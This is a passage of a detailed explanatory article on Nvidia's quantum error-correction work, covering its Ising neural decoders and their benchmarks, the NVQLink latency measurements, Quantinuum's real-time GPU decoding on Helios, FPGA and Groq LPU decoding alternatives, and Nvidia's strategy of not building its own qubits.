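| 9 | 2.9-fold |
| 13 | 5.6-fold |
| 21 | 31-fold |
| 31 | 348-fold |

The upper rows are the relevant ones for experiments in the next few years. But the practical gain is still large. With a pre-decoder, a distance-13 patch of 253 physical qubits has fewer logical errors than a distance-31 patch of 1,441 qubits with Chromobius alone. No surface-code result for Ising shows a gain close to this.

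In its announcement, Nvidia calls Chromobius the state of the art. That is fair among decoders that combine reasonable speed and accuracy, but two decoders named in Nvidia's own paper make fewer errors. VibeLSD reaches a target error rate with about as many qubits as a surface code needs, although its developers haven't yet shown that it can run in real time at large distances. Google's AlphaQubit 2 achieves nearly optimal accuracy on both surface and color codes with enough training. So Ising's 348-fold gain over Chromobius doesn't make it the most accurate color-code decoder. Even with that gain, color codes in Nvidia's simulations need more qubits than surface codes to store information at a given logical error rate, including when PyMatching decodes the surface codes without a pre-decoder. The argument for color codes still depends on their easier logical gates, which the simulations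 don't include.

At a physical error rate of 0.1%, closer to today's best hardware, the speed advantage nearly disappears on smaller patches. At distance 13, Chromobius alone takes 10.0 microseconds per round and the full pipeline takes 9.8. Both are too slow for one decoder to keep up with a superconducting chip, but fast enough for a trapped-ion machine such as Quantinuum's, whose rounds can last milliseconds. The gain in accuracy would matter most there, and Ising would have to compete with slower decoders that are more accurate than Chromobius.

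### What outsiders found

Researchers at the University of California San Diego tested Nvidia's surface-code network at distance 9. According to Quantum Computing Report, the network reduced the logical error rate 1.66-fold and made PyMatching up to 2.12 times as fast. The accuracy figure matches the one in Nvidia's paper for the Accurate model at distance 9 and a physical error rate of 0.6%, which suggests that outsiders can reproduce at least some of Nvidia's results. The speed figure appears to cover only PyMatching's part of the work. In the April paper, PyMatching also ran more than twice as fast when it followed the Fast model at distance 13 and a physical error rate of 0.3%, but the whole pipeline was slower than PyMatching alone.

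The San Diego team also studied bivariate bicycle codes, which pack information more densely. One of them stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits, about as many as a surface code of the same distance uses for a single logical qubit. But its checks connect qubits far apart on the chip, and Ising's small sliding filters can't capture those connections. The researchers instead used a multilayer perceptron, a network whose structure doesn't depend on which positions are neighbours. It reduced logical errors 14-fold at the lowest error rates they tested, but the benefit disappeared at higher ones. The team plans to try graph neural networks next, which can handle arbitrary connections. Ising has no model for these codes, so the 14-fold gain is not evidence of its performance.

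Wegmann, Augoustis and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich found in *ZeroG* that the Fast surface-code model followed by PyMatching was only as accurate as PyMatching alone. That fits the product page's 1.1-fold gain but contradicts the model card's claim of at least a twofold gain. Promatch, an older pre-decoder that uses fixed rules instead of a neural network, also matched PyMatching's accuracy when paired with it. A designer who only wants to make the syndrome sparser without losing accuracy may therefore not need AI.

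Wegmann and colleagues mainly criticize the second stage. Across the distances they studied, pre-decoders removed at least 90% of the errors, but the decoders that followed ran at most six times faster, and the gain shrank on larger patches. They attribute this to the design of those decoders, which still search a graph of every check in the block even when only a few have fired. Nvidia's measurements show a similar gap. Its 42.6-million-parameter network makes the syndrome nearly a hundred times sparser at low error rates, but correlated PyMatching ran at most seven times faster on the network's output.

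The Munich team's alternative, Zero-G, works only with the detection events that remain. Before the experiment, it calculates the shortest path between every pair of checks and stores the results in a table. When a thinned syndrome arrives, it looks up the distances between the remaining events and joins the closest pairs first. This quick solution is often wrong because joining a close pair early can leave two distant events to be joined later. Zero-G therefore tries many small rearrangements in random order and keeps the best result. Users can trade speed for accuracy by setting the number of attempts.

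Zero-G, run as a second stage after Fast, took less than 350 nanoseconds on average for distances up to 15 and physical error rates up to 0.5%. It was about ten times faster than PyMatching on small patches and up to 30 times faster on large ones. But it was less accurate, and in the worst case, at distance 15 and a physical error rate of 0.1%, it made 40% more logical errors than PyMatching. These times can't include the neural network, because Fast alone needed about 31 microseconds for a 13-round block in Nvidia's tests. Almost all the delay would therefore come from Ising if the second stage were as fast as Zero-G.

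### Neural decoders that work alone

Other groups have trained networks to do all the decoding, without a second stage. Google presented one such network, AlphaQubit 2, in December 2025 as a real-time decoder for surface and color codes. Nvidia's team offers little comparison with it apart from the doubts about lattice surgery described in the previous section. Nvidia's published running times don't include AlphaQubit 2, so they don't show which decoder is faster on the same hardware. Barter, Bridgeman and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learning decoders for fusion-based quantum computing in real time*, point to another advantage of Google's approach, which is that the original AlphaQubit learned from experimental data as well as simulations. This helps a decoder recognise errors that a simulator leaves out. Nvidia trained its released decoders only on simulated errors.

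Barter and colleagues at the photonic quantum computing company PsiQuantum and the chip maker AMD developed a decoder called PRISM. In photonic machines like PsiQuantum's, a dominant source of errors is erasure, which leaves a measurement outcome missing or unreliable. Erasures occur when a photon is lost or when a fusion, a joint measurement on two photons, fails. Some fusions fail even if every component works perfectly. The hardware flags the affected outcomes, and PRISM uses their locations along with the syndrome. In simulations of surface, color and denser codes with distances up to 24, it matched the accuracy of integer-programming decoders, which search for the single most likely set of errors and are usually much slower. A compressed version on an AMD FPGA took 6.59 microseconds for a block comparable to eight rounds of a distance-8 surface code. PRISM's running time is the same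 for every input, so a difficult syndrome can't delay the machine. In Ising's pipeline, only the neural network has a fixed running time, and PyMatching can still be slow.

These results are for a different kind of machine and noise, so they don't show whether PRISM is better than Ising. But they weaken Nvidia's case that a neural network should be only the first stage. That case depends on lattice surgery, which neither PRISM's tests nor Ising's cover.

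Smaller networks may be enough for the next generation of experiments. Yan and colleagues compared five types of neural decoder on surface codes up to distance 9. A simple network trained on ten million examples consistently beat more elaborate ones trained on the usual amount of data. Networks with about 100,000 parameters, a ninth as many as Fast has, came close to the best accuracy they could reach. Accuracy fell when all knowledge of the code's geometry was removed, and the most reliable designs detected local patterns before combining information over time. Nvidia's networks are consistent with much of this, since they are simple, local and trained on billions of examples. But the study gives little reason to think that machines with distances up to 9 need networks as large as Nvidia's, or the data-centre GPUs that run them.

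The biggest decoder speed-up that Nvidia advertises, up to 13,000-fold, is for TCBP-JOBS, an algorithm the company added to CUDA-Q in November, not for Ising. It applies to offline research. Researchers who compare codes or estimate very low logical error rates have to decode enormous numbers of simulated experiments, so they need high throughput but not low latency.

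## How are Nvidia's processors connected to quantum processors, and are they fast enough?

Decoder benchmarks usually start timing when the syndrome is already in the computer's memory. In a working machine, these check results first have to travel from the quantum processor's controller to the decoder, and the answer has to travel back. Nvidia's link, NVQLink, allows a round trip of about 4 microseconds. That is fast enough for every type of quantum computer now in use, but decoding on a GPU takes much longer than the round trip.

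### One error signal, from readout to correction

Suppose a data qubit flips inside a distance-13 patch on a superconducting chip. In the next round, two of the check qubits beside it give changed results. To read the check qubits, the controller sends a microwave pulse towards each one and records the returning signal, which differs slightly for 0 and 1. In the 17-qubit experiment of Yang and colleagues, sampling this signal continued for 222 nanoseconds after the pulse ended. The controller then reduces each signal to one bit, so the results from all 168 checks in a round fit into a 32-byte message.

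An FPGA in the controller puts the bits into an Ethernet packet and sends it to the network card of a GPU computer. The card writes the data straight into the GPU's memory, so the main processor and the operating system never handle the packet. A small program already running on the GPU waits for data. When the packet arrives, the decoder works out a correction and the GPU triggers the network card to send it back. The controller then records the correction or applies it with a pulse.

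Caldwell and colleagues timed this journey without a decoder. Their FPGA sent time-stamped 32-byte messages to an RTX PRO 6000 GPU, which returned them unchanged. After a short warm-up, the round trip took 3.84 microseconds on average and 3.96 at most, with a standard deviation of 35 nanoseconds. The table combines this result with times from two other tests. The decoding time covers the smaller Ising model, Fast, followed by PyMatching, at a physical error rate of 0.3%.

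| Stage | Time in microseconds | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the readout signal | 0.22 | Yang and colleagues, real chip |
| Controller to GPU memory and back | 3.84 | Caldwell and colleagues, no decoding |
| Decoding a block of 13 rounds | 48 | Chamberland and colleagues, simulated errors |
| Other delays in the control electronics | 0.18 | Yang and colleagues, real chip |

The sum is about 52 microseconds, or about 50 rounds on a superconducting chip. This is a rough estimate because the stages ran on different equipment, and it leaves out the transfer from the GPU to the conventional processor that runs PyMatching. But decoding accounts for more than 90% of the total, so even a link with no delay would shorten the loop by about 7%. A test of the complete loop on superconducting hardware may follow. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing cudaq-realtime for programming the Logical QPU* (2026),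 IQM and the instrument maker Zurich Instruments were building a demonstrator in March with a 20-qubit processor and NVQLink.

### What NVQLink specifies

NVQLink is a design for a complete system rather than a particular cable or chip. Its three main parts are the quantum processor's controller, a "real-time host" containing GPUs and conventional processors, and a network connecting the two. A separate, ordinary computer accepts jobs from users. Nvidia provides a communication protocol and a free circuit design that controller makers can add to their FPGAs. The rest of the network is standard Ethernet or InfiniBand equipment.

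The controller maker supplies everything that touches the qubits: the pulse generators, readout electronics, firmware and the compiler that translates a program into the controller's own instructions. Caldwell and colleagues count dozens of pulse-processor designs in the industry, most of them secret and each with its own instruction set. Their draft requirements therefore protect makers' control over their products by requiring that makers be able to reprogram the firmware in the field and encrypt the pulse instructions so that the GPU computer cannot read them.

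This division also leaves the strict timing of the pulses to the controller. The GPU computer only has to return its result within an agreed time, and the controller fits that result into its schedule.

Nvidia considered putting the controller on a card inside the GPU computer, which would avoid the network. But a computer has few slots for such cards, and a large quantum processor needs many controllers. Ethernet lets designers add controllers through switches, and the team found the extra delay acceptable. Unlike reliable connections, NVQLink doesn't resend lost packets, because the wait would disrupt the timing of the packets behind them. Nvidia specifies its 100-gigabit cables for less than one wrong bit in 10¹⁵. If a patch sends 100 bytes every microsecond, including packet headers, that is at most one error every two weeks. Users who need more protection can send each packet twice.

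The design sets no maximum latency, minimum throughput or network layout, so using NVQLink does not guarantee a 4-microsecond round trip. *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) reports a separate measurement on a DGX Spark desktop computer. The FPGA sent 128-byte messages over a slower 10-gigabit link, and either the computer's CPU or its GPU returned them.

| Round trip in microseconds | Conventional processor | GPU |
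|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.74 | 6.40 |
| 99th percentile | 3.03 | 245 |
| Longest | 7.19 | about 650 |

One GPU round trip in a hundred took 245 microseconds or more. The delays occurred at both message rates tested, and the GPU path worked only after fixes to Nvidia's host software. The result may be specific to the DGX Spark, whose GPU shares a chip with the conventional processor. In Nvidia's own test, the network card and GPU were separate devices. Still, the comparison supports one of Nvidia's draft requirements, that users be able to measure round-trip latency themselves and see every sample, not just the average.

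### How CUDA-Q makes a real-time call

Programs often reach quantum computers through web-style interfaces, which are too slow for decisions in the middle of a computation. CUDA-Q instead lets a programmer write the quantum operations and the calls to a decoder in the same C++ program. The function for this is `device_call`, and Caldwell and colleagues show how it works with a T gate, which uses up a specially prepared extra qubit:

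1. Before the run, the software tells the decoder which check results to expect and which logical measurements they affect.
2. After each round, the quantum program calls the decoder and passes on the new check results. This call only adds them to a queue, so the next round can begin.
3. The program measures the extra logical qubit and calls the decoder again, this time to ask whether the outcome needs correcting. Now the program waits.
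4. The decoder returns one bit. If it is 1, the program applies a corrective gate to the logical qubit that is receiving the T gate.

The programmer can write the same source code for different machines, but the compiler must treat them differently. For a superconducting chip, the compiler translates everything in advance and loads the instructions onto the FPGAs. During the run, the FPGAs send data directly to the GPU, because there is no time to route it through the host's conventional processor. An ion or neutral-atom machine leaves enough time for that processor to relay data, call the decoder and even send new pulse instructions while the program runs. The host could then change the decoder's settings in response to earlier results.

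### Quantinuum's demonstration on Helios

The most complete test of this arrangement so far ran on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion computer. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes a small computation with error-corrected qubits in which an Nvidia GPU decoded errors and the results guided later operations. Quantinuum believes this is the first universal, fault-tolerant computation to use real-time GPU decoding, according to the press release in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026). "Universal" means that the machine can combine its gates into any quantum program.

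Helios used a decoder that combined belief propagation with ordered-statistics decoding, rather than Ising. Ordered-statistics decoding takes over when the probability estimates from belief propagation fail to settle on a consistent answer. It ranks the possible errors by how uncertain the estimates are and solves a set of equations to find a combination that explains the syndrome. The decoder ran on a Grace Hopper system, which joins a conventional processor and a data-centre GPU, and exchanged data with Helios over NVQLink.

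Quantinuum used Bring's code, for which Ising has no model. The code stores eight logical qubits in 30 data qubits and has distance 3, while eight surface-code patches of the same distance would need 72. It is related to the surface code, but it is defined on a curved surface and cannot be laid flat on a chip without long connections. This is not a problem on Helios, where any two ions can interact directly. However, the code makes decoding harder, because one physical error can affect several logical qubits in the block.

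The team used the code's symmetries to perform some logical gates with few physical operations. For gates outside the Clifford group, Helios prepared a special state in a seven-qubit color code, temporarily joined that code to the main block, and transferred the gate by measurement. At seven points in the computation, the next operation depended on a decoded measurement, giving 128 possible paths.

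EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) reports from the paper that Helios called the decoder 61,428 times over 31,600 completed runs. The median processing time was 1.17 milliseconds, 1% of calls took longer than 11.54 milliseconds, and the slowest took 34.17 milliseconds. The paper compares these times with 40 milliseconds for a circuit with a single layer of operations, so even the slowest call finished within one layer. The NVQLink test by Caldwell and colleagues suggests that the network added only a few microseconds, about 0.01% of the layer's duration.

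In a separate benchmark, the decoder's corrections lowered the error rate of the eight-qubit block from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of logical gates, a 15-fold improvement. The exact figure depends on an assumption in the curve fit. The benchmark compares corrected results with uncorrected ones, so it doesn't show that a GPU decodes more accurately than a conventional processor. A conventional processor would give the same answers if it ran the same algorithm in time.

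The hardest part of the experiment was a Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Of 1,600 runs, 1,205 passed the team's checks. Among those, the three qubits gave the expected result 64.6% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The GPU decoded in real time at the decision points. The team decoded the final measurements afterwards, which didn't affect the computation because no later operation depended on them. The modest success rate shows that the machine is far from running useful programs, for reasons that have little to do with its link to the GPU.

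The experiment continued earlier work by the two companies. Quantinuum had reported that a GPU decoder in the Helios control engine improved the fidelity of logical operations by more than 3%, and by March 2026 the companies had decoded Bring's code on Helios in real time. The new experiment also used the decoder's results to steer a computation with non-Clifford gates.

### Do trapped-ion machines need GPUs?

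Helios could tolerate a millisecond's delay in decoding because trapped-ion machines run slowly and their qubits keep their state for seconds. On a superconducting chip, the same delay would span about a thousand rounds of error correction, so the decoder from the Helios experiment would need a much faster implementation to be useful there.

Because trapped-ion machines are slow, they may not need a GPU to decode errors. Quantinuum first decoded errors in real time in 2021, using conventional processors. Ye, Maksymov and Delfosse (2026), in *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU*, simulated much larger programs, with up to 408 logical qubits and a million T gates, for trapped-ion machines of the kind their employer, IonQ, builds. A single conventional processor handled all the decoding, including for the units that prepare the special states T gates need. With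 rounds of 1 to 5 milliseconds and an error probability of one in 10,000 per two-qubit gate, waiting for the decoder lengthened the programs by less than 0.3%. When the error probability was five times as high, the delay stayed below 12%.

The simulations don't prove that one processor could serve a large version of Helios, because IonQ's architecture differs from Quantinuum's and codes that pack logical qubits more densely can take longer to decode. But they weaken the press release's claim that GPUs "provide the classical computing power needed." The Helios experiment shows that a GPU is fast enough for trapped ions, but it doesn't show that a GPU is necessary.

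### The case for FPGAs

On superconducting chips, FPGAs have an obvious advantage because the decoder can sit inside the controller. Yang and colleagues' feedback loop took 550 nanoseconds, a seventh as long as an NVQLink round trip without any decoding. The FPGA took 20 nanoseconds to turn check results into a syndrome, 124 to decode it and 4 to update the record of errors. When the team allowed less than 550 nanoseconds for the loop, the correction arrived too late and the fidelity fell. The FPGA also took the same time in every round because it follows a fixed sequence of steps.

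The team's decoder is a small recurrent neural network, which carries information from one round to the next. They stored each weight in 6 bits so that the network would fit on the FPGA. On recorded data, its logical error rate was 6.9% per round, about the same as the 7.2% for matching. Both rates are far too high for a useful logical qubit, so the experiment is evidence about speed and integration rather than good error correction. The team also used the feedback during a non-Clifford logical rotation, but the procedure was not fault-tolerant and they discarded some of the runs.

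Larger codes need larger networks, which eventually require more multipliers than an FPGA has. Yang and colleagues estimate that today's best FPGAs could hold such a decoder for codes up to about distance 13. Beyond that, designers would have to use several chips, reuse the same circuits for different calculations or find a network that needs fewer multipliers.

*Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (2026) introduces Rapids, a decoder that keeps up with a distance-19 surface code on one FPGA at a microsecond per round. Rapids takes 20 microseconds to return an answer, but it makes only one logical error for every 240 made by earlier hardware decoders that work in real time. It also works for color codes and for the bivariate bicycle code with 144 data qubits that the San Diego researchers studied. On that code, it is 16 times more accurate than Relay,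 a form of belief propagation that IBM runs on AMD's FPGAs. Nvidia therefore can't assume that FPGAs will be limited to small patches or low accuracy.

The 20 microseconds matter most in programs with many T gates, each of which may have to wait for an answer. A billion successive waits take less than six hours at 20 microseconds each, but three and a half days at 300 microseconds each. The Ising pipeline would need roughly 300 microseconds per T gate at distance 13 if it decoded windows of 39 rounds at the speed in the table above and each gate waited for two windows.

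Caldwell and colleagues point out that longer waits also add errors in proportion to the time. A slower decoder can therefore force a designer to use a larger patch, which takes longer to decode.

### The case for GPUs

GPUs can make up for slow individual answers by processing many blocks of syndrome data at once. In the parallel scheme described earlier, the software first decodes separated windows of rounds and then decodes the gaps between them. Suppose a window covers n₁ rounds, a gap covers n₂, and each takes time T to decode, including the overlapping rounds on either side. New data for one window and one gap arrive over (n₁ + n₂) × T_round, where T_round is the length of a round. Decoding them takes 2T. To keep up, the machine needs at least

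N = 2T / ((n₁ + n₂) × T_round)

decoders working at the same time. With the 39-round windows above, T is about 145 microseconds. If a window and a gap each contribute 13 new rounds and a round lasts 1 microsecond, N is about 11. So one distance-13 logical qubit would need 12 Ising pipelines.

They do not have to be 12 separate GPUs, because one GPU can decode several blocks together through batching. Chamberland and colleagues calculate that batching can reduce the number of parallel decoders by a factor of up to 12.5. This matters in lattice surgery, where merged patches contain many blocks. Batching raises throughput but does not produce any single answer sooner.

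The other main argument for GPUs is flexibility. In an error-corrected program, each logical gate changes which errors can trigger which checks, so the decoder needs different data for different gates. The noise also drifts, and researchers keep proposing new codes and decoding methods. Engineers can load new software onto a GPU quickly, but a new decoder for an FPGA usually means designing and testing a new circuit. NVIDIA says its belief-propagation decoder can handle any code in the same large family as Bring's code. For a company still choosing its code, that flexibility could matter more than saving a few microseconds.

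Those GPUs don't have to be expensive. In *Engineering Low-Latency, High-Throughput Quantum Decoders on NVIDIA GPUs*, Markidis, Pennati and Peng (2026) ran Relay, with ordered-statistics decoding as a fallback, on two Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the A100 and the GH200, and one consumer card, the RTX 5080. The hardest test was a bivariate bicycle code with 90 data qubits and eight logical qubits. They submitted simulated syndromes in bursts and compared the fastest settings on each GPU.

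| | RTX 5080 | GH200 |
|---|---|---|
| Syndromes decoded per second | 5,950 | 6,500 |
| Median time to answer a batch | 17.6 milliseconds | 156 milliseconds |
| Syndromes in each batch | 16 | 256 |
| Batches in progress at once | 6 | 4 |

The consumer card reached 91% of the larger GPU's throughput and returned results almost nine times sooner. Most of the difference comes from batch size. A large GPU needs large batches to stay busy, and every syndrome has to wait for its whole batch to finish. When Markidis and colleagues required an answer within 20 milliseconds, the GH200 had to use smaller batches and processed only 4,030 syndromes per second.

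Part of the team's gain came from storing the decoder's messages as 8-bit integers. On the RTX 5080 this halved the time per syndrome at a physical error rate of 0.3%, while the logical error rate rose only from 0.62% to 0.65%. Smaller messages use less memory and move faster, which helps on the RTX 5080 because its memory is slower than a data-centre GPU's.

These response times are all in milliseconds, though, which is fast enough for ions and neutral atoms but not for superconducting chips. On the study's distance-9 surface code, with a limit of 10 milliseconds per answer, the RTX 5080 decoded about 20,000 nine-round blocks per second, or 180,000 rounds. A trapped-ion qubit with one round per millisecond produces 1,000 rounds per second, so one card could keep up with about 180 logical qubits. A superconducting qubit produces a million rounds per second, so a single logical qubit would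 need six cards, even without overlapping windows. PyMatching or Ising would be faster on this code, so the comparison is unfavourable to GPUs. Still, the study supports using commodity GPUs only for machines with slow rounds.

### Nvidia's proposal to decode on Groq chips

In December 2026, Nvidia proposed moving decoding to a different kind of processor, the language processing units (LPUs) in its Groq 3 LPX rack. Nvidia says decoding needs high throughput and answers within about 10 microseconds. The estimated GPU loop time for a distance-13 patch is five times as long.

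The LPU differs from a GPU in how it schedules work and where it keeps data. A GPU schedules calculations during a run and fetches much of its data from separate memory chips. Markidis and colleagues found that in one of the decoder's two main steps, an A100 GPU held 97% of the threads it had room for but issued instructions in only 51% of clock cycles, mainly because the threads were waiting for data. Belief propagation does little arithmetic for each number it fetches, so speeding up the arithmetic would not help much.

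An LPU has 500 megabytes of memory on the chip, enough for several decoding windows. Before the program starts, the compiler fixes what every part of each chip will do in every clock cycle, even when the program runs across many chips. The delay is therefore predictable, as on an FPGA, but programmers can change the decoder by compiling new software. The rack has 16 trays with 16 LPUs each, and every tray has two 400-gigabit Ethernet connections.

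Nvidia tested two decoders based on belief propagation. The summary on its blog post, which the company's own AI model generated, gives three speed comparisons:

- For surface codes, the LPU version is more than ten times faster than PyMatching on a conventional processor.
- For the 144-qubit bivariate bicycle code, its latency is more than a hundred times lower than that of Relay on a GPU.
- Each step of the Relay calculation runs 14 times faster than on an FPGA.

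According to the same summary, the LPU decoders are at least roughly as accurate as the best decoders on other chips. The FPGA comparison is the least complete, because total latency also depends on the number of steps and the time needed to move data. An FPGA inside the controller avoids the trip over NVQLink that an LPU requires. A 4-microsecond round trip would no longer be a minor delay for a decoder that finishes in a few microseconds.

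The hundredfold advantage over a GPU is the most informative figure, because Nvidia makes both chips and was not trying to outperform a competitor's product. In October 2025, Caldwell and colleagues called GPUs "particularly well suited" to decoding many windows in parallel. In the December 2026 diagram described earlier, LPUs do the decoding instead and also classify the readout signals. Nvidia presents this as a vision for future machines, so it is not abandoning GPU decoding on slower hardware such as Helios. But its engineers now favour LPUs for codes and machines that need answers within about 10 microseconds. NVQLink can accommodate the change, because the draft requirements allow FPGAs and other specialised chips in the real-time host alongside GPUs.

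## Why does Nvidia not build its own quantum processor?

NVQLink ends at the controller, and other companies make everything beyond it. ARPU's *Nvidia Positions Itself as Key Enabler of Quantum Computing* reports that Tim Costa, then Nvidia's senior director for quantum computing, told Bloomberg in March 2025, "We do not build a quantum computer." Nvidia's executives explain the choice mostly by comparing it with the company's other businesses, while outside observers see it as a bet on an unsettled technology.

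### What the executives say

In an interview for *NVIDIA's Quantum Strategy* (Choucair, 2025), Sam Stanwyck pointed out that Nvidia doesn't build self-driving cars or robots either, but helps the companies that do. He said the company's mission in quantum computing is to use AI and accelerated computing to help the companies that build quantum computers.

The comparison with self-driving cars is imperfect. Nvidia's chip does the computing in a car and the carmaker supplies the vehicle around it, but in a quantum computer, the one step that a conventional machine can't imitate happens in another company's chip. Quantum companies could also replace Nvidia's chips with their own designs, as Tesla did in 2019 after using Nvidia's computers in its cars.

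Stanwyck gave a better argument a few months after the Ising launch, in Laser Focus World's *What's Nvidia's quantum strategy?* He described a quantum processor as an accelerator that will work as part of a GPU supercomputer, and estimated that error correction makes up 99% of what a running quantum computer does. If he is right and GPUs do the decoding, Nvidia can supply a large part of the machine without making qubits.

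He also said that hardware makers become customers long before they have a useful machine. They simulate their designs first, and simulations of quantum computers run well on GPUs. PsiQuantum, for example, is adding Nvidia's simulators to its own software for a 450-fold speed-up. Google, which makes its own quantum chips, used Nvidia GPUs in 2024 to simulate the physics of its devices. Hardware makers would probably be more reluctant to rely on Nvidia's software for their design work if Nvidia sold a competing processor.

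### What observers infer

Nobody knows which type of qubit will win, and Nvidia's peers have made different choices. ITPro's *Why does Nvidia have a no-chip quantum strategy?* lists Intel's silicon spin qubits, Google and IBM's superconducting qubits, and Microsoft's topological qubits. Trapped ions, neutral atoms and photons are also candidates. Arit Kumar Bishwas, a director at the consultancy PwC, told ITPro that Nvidia was right to stay out of chips "for now". In his view, Nvidia earns money from software and hybrid systems while start-ups carry the hardware risk. He said it can still buy a chip maker or form a joint venture once a winner emerges.

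ARPU's *Why Is Nvidia Unifying Classical and Quantum Computing?* goes further and concludes that whoever wins will "almost certainly" have to plug into an Nvidia system. The FPGA decoders and IonQ's single-processor simulations make that much less certain. But Nvidia's choice of partners does fit a strategy of selling to competing quantum companies. Its October 2025 announcement of NVQLink named 17 makers of quantum processors. Stanwyck says Nvidia works closely with almost every company making photonic processors, and the four he names compete with one another.

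Timing probably mattered as well, because an Nvidia processor would have started far behind those of IBM and Google. Stanwyck, who had worked at Rigetti, became Nvidia's first quantum hire in 2021. IBM had put a quantum processor online for public use five years earlier, and Google had spent years developing superconducting chips.

### Huang's forecasts

Jensen Huang's timeline for quantum computing gave Nvidia little reason to hurry. On 7 January 2025, he told financial analysts that 15 years for "very useful quantum computers" would be on the early side, 30 would be on the late side, and many people would believe 20. ITPro reports that shares in leading quantum companies, including Nvidia's partners IonQ and Rigetti, fell by up to 40%.

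On 20 March, Huang invited the heads of several quantum companies to a panel at Nvidia's annual conference, for its Quantum Day. He joked that he had asked them to explain why he was wrong. He seems to have regretted the effect of his words more than the forecast, although many reports treated the event as a retraction and ITPro calls it "a mea culpa of sorts". In the explanation that ITPro quotes, he didn't offer a shorter estimate. He said that building Nvidia and its CUDA software had taken more than 20 years, so a horizon of that length was "really nothing" to him. He also called quantum technology "insanely complicated" and said he would expect it to take years.

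Jensen Huang sounded more optimistic in Paris on 11 June 2025, when he said that quantum computing was reaching an "inflection point", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Sees Quantum Computing Reaching 'Inflection Point'*. He added that machines combining quantum and conventional processors would be able to solve some interesting problems in the coming years. This and his earlier statement could both turn out to be true, because solving some interesting problems is a lower bar than being very useful.

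From then on, Huang talked less about when quantum computers would be useful and more about how they would connect to Nvidia's products. At the NVQLink launch in October 2025, he said that "in the near future" every scientific supercomputer built on Nvidia GPUs would be tightly coupled with quantum processors. On 17 November, when Nvidia announced that supercomputing centres were adopting the link, he said that future supercomputers would be "quantum-GPU systems". His April 2026 statement about the control plane, which Quartz (2026) prints in full, was also about this connection. He did not give a new date for a very useful machine in any of these statements.

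The strategy continued during Huang's absence in November 2026. He stepped down on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). While he was away, Nvidia announced a collaboration with IBM, its most prominent agreement so far with a company that builds complete quantum computers. Krysta Svore, who leads Nvidia's applied quantum research, spoke for the company.

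Quantum shares have moved sharply in both directions on Nvidia news. Quartz reported that IonQ and D-Wave each gained 50% in the week of the Ising launch. Prior (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reinstatement Sparks Quantum Rally*, reported that four quantum companies rose by 10% to 15% on the day of Huang's return. Nvidia itself rose 32% that day and the technology sector recovered, so those gains are weak evidence about quantum computing in particular. The fall in January 2025 is the clearest case, because it followed a specific remark. Nvidia's partners sell shares to fund their research, and a comment from their supplier's chief executive can make that funding more expensive.

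### The research centre in Boston

Two days before Quantum Day, Nvidia announced the Accelerated Quantum Research Center in Boston. Choucair lists its first partners as the hardware makers Quantinuum and QuEra, the controller maker Quantum Machines, and universities including Harvard and MIT. Nvidia equipped the centre with GB200 NVL72 systems, racks that each join 72 of its data-centre GPUs, and planned to open it later in 2025. It also planned to place quantum processors from several companies beside these racks. In a blog post about the centre, Nvidia lists research on error correction, on algorithms that divide work between quantum and conventional processors, and on using AI to compile quantum programs.

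A recent job advert gives a better idea of the engineering involved. Quantum Careers lists the post, *Senior HPC and Quantum Systems Engineer*, under IonQ, but the text is Nvidia's. The engineer will help build and run a GPU cluster connected to neutral-atom, trapped-ion and superconducting processors. The duties include power, cooling, timing and job scheduling, and the advert distinguishes the post from pure research. Nvidia wants to learn how to run quantum processors in a data centre because it needs that knowledge whether or not it makes them.

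Nvidia's quantum centre does not yet have a quantum processor on site. In September 2026, IonQ secured the first spot for one, with installation due in 2027, about two years after Nvidia announced the centre (Holloway, 2026, *IonQ's Nvidia Quantum Deal Lands in 2027, Not This Week*). Until then, Nvidia's engineers depend on machines at other sites, such as Quantinuum's Helios, to test their products on real qubits.

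IonQ and Quantinuum compete directly. The partners Nvidia named for the centre in March 2025 included Quantinuum but not IonQ. As a supplier, Nvidia can host both companies' technology more easily than it could as a rival manufacturer.

### Stakes in hardware companies

Nvidia also owns small parts of some hardware makers. In May 2025, The Quantum Insider reported that it was considering a stake in PsiQuantum. That September, its venture capital arm, NVentures, joined funding rounds at three companies within about a week:

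| Company | Type of qubit | Size of the whole round |
|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum | trapped ions | $600 million |
| QuEra | neutral atoms | more than $230 million, including earlier investors' money |
| PsiQuantum | photons | $1 billion |

Other investors provided much of this money, and Nvidia didn't disclose its own contributions. The rounds valued Quantinuum at $10 billion and PsiQuantum at $7 billion. Nvidia has backed three different types of qubit, so it gains if any of them succeeds. The stakes also make Nvidia slightly less neutral, since it now has a financial interest in some of its customers but not others.

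### How IBM and Google work

IBM and Google build their own processors and develop the error-correcting codes, decoders and software to go with them. The argument for doing this is that each part limits the others. For example, IBM's researchers developed the 144-qubit bivariate bicycle code, which is useful only on a chip with long connections and with a decoder that can handle it. IBM can plan the code, chip and decoder together. Nvidia has to wait for a hardware maker to choose a code, or guess which one it will choose. The first Ising decoders covered only the surface code.

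However, once a code is public, others can write decoders for it. Nvidia's December work on Groq chips includes a decoder for this code. Joint design gives IBM a head start, but a supplier with faster chips can reduce it.

IBM also buys some of what it needs from other companies. Under the plan announced on 16 November 2026, Nvidia's DGX B200 computers will stand beside IBM quantum computers, including ones with the 120-qubit Nighthawk processor. IBM (2026) says Nighthawk can run circuits of up to 7,500 two-qubit operations. Researchers from Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, will help study how several quantum processors could share one computation and how conventional computing should grow with them. IBM and Nvidia have also worked with the French hardware maker Pasqal so that Slurm, a common supercomputer scheduler, can allocate time on quantum processors.

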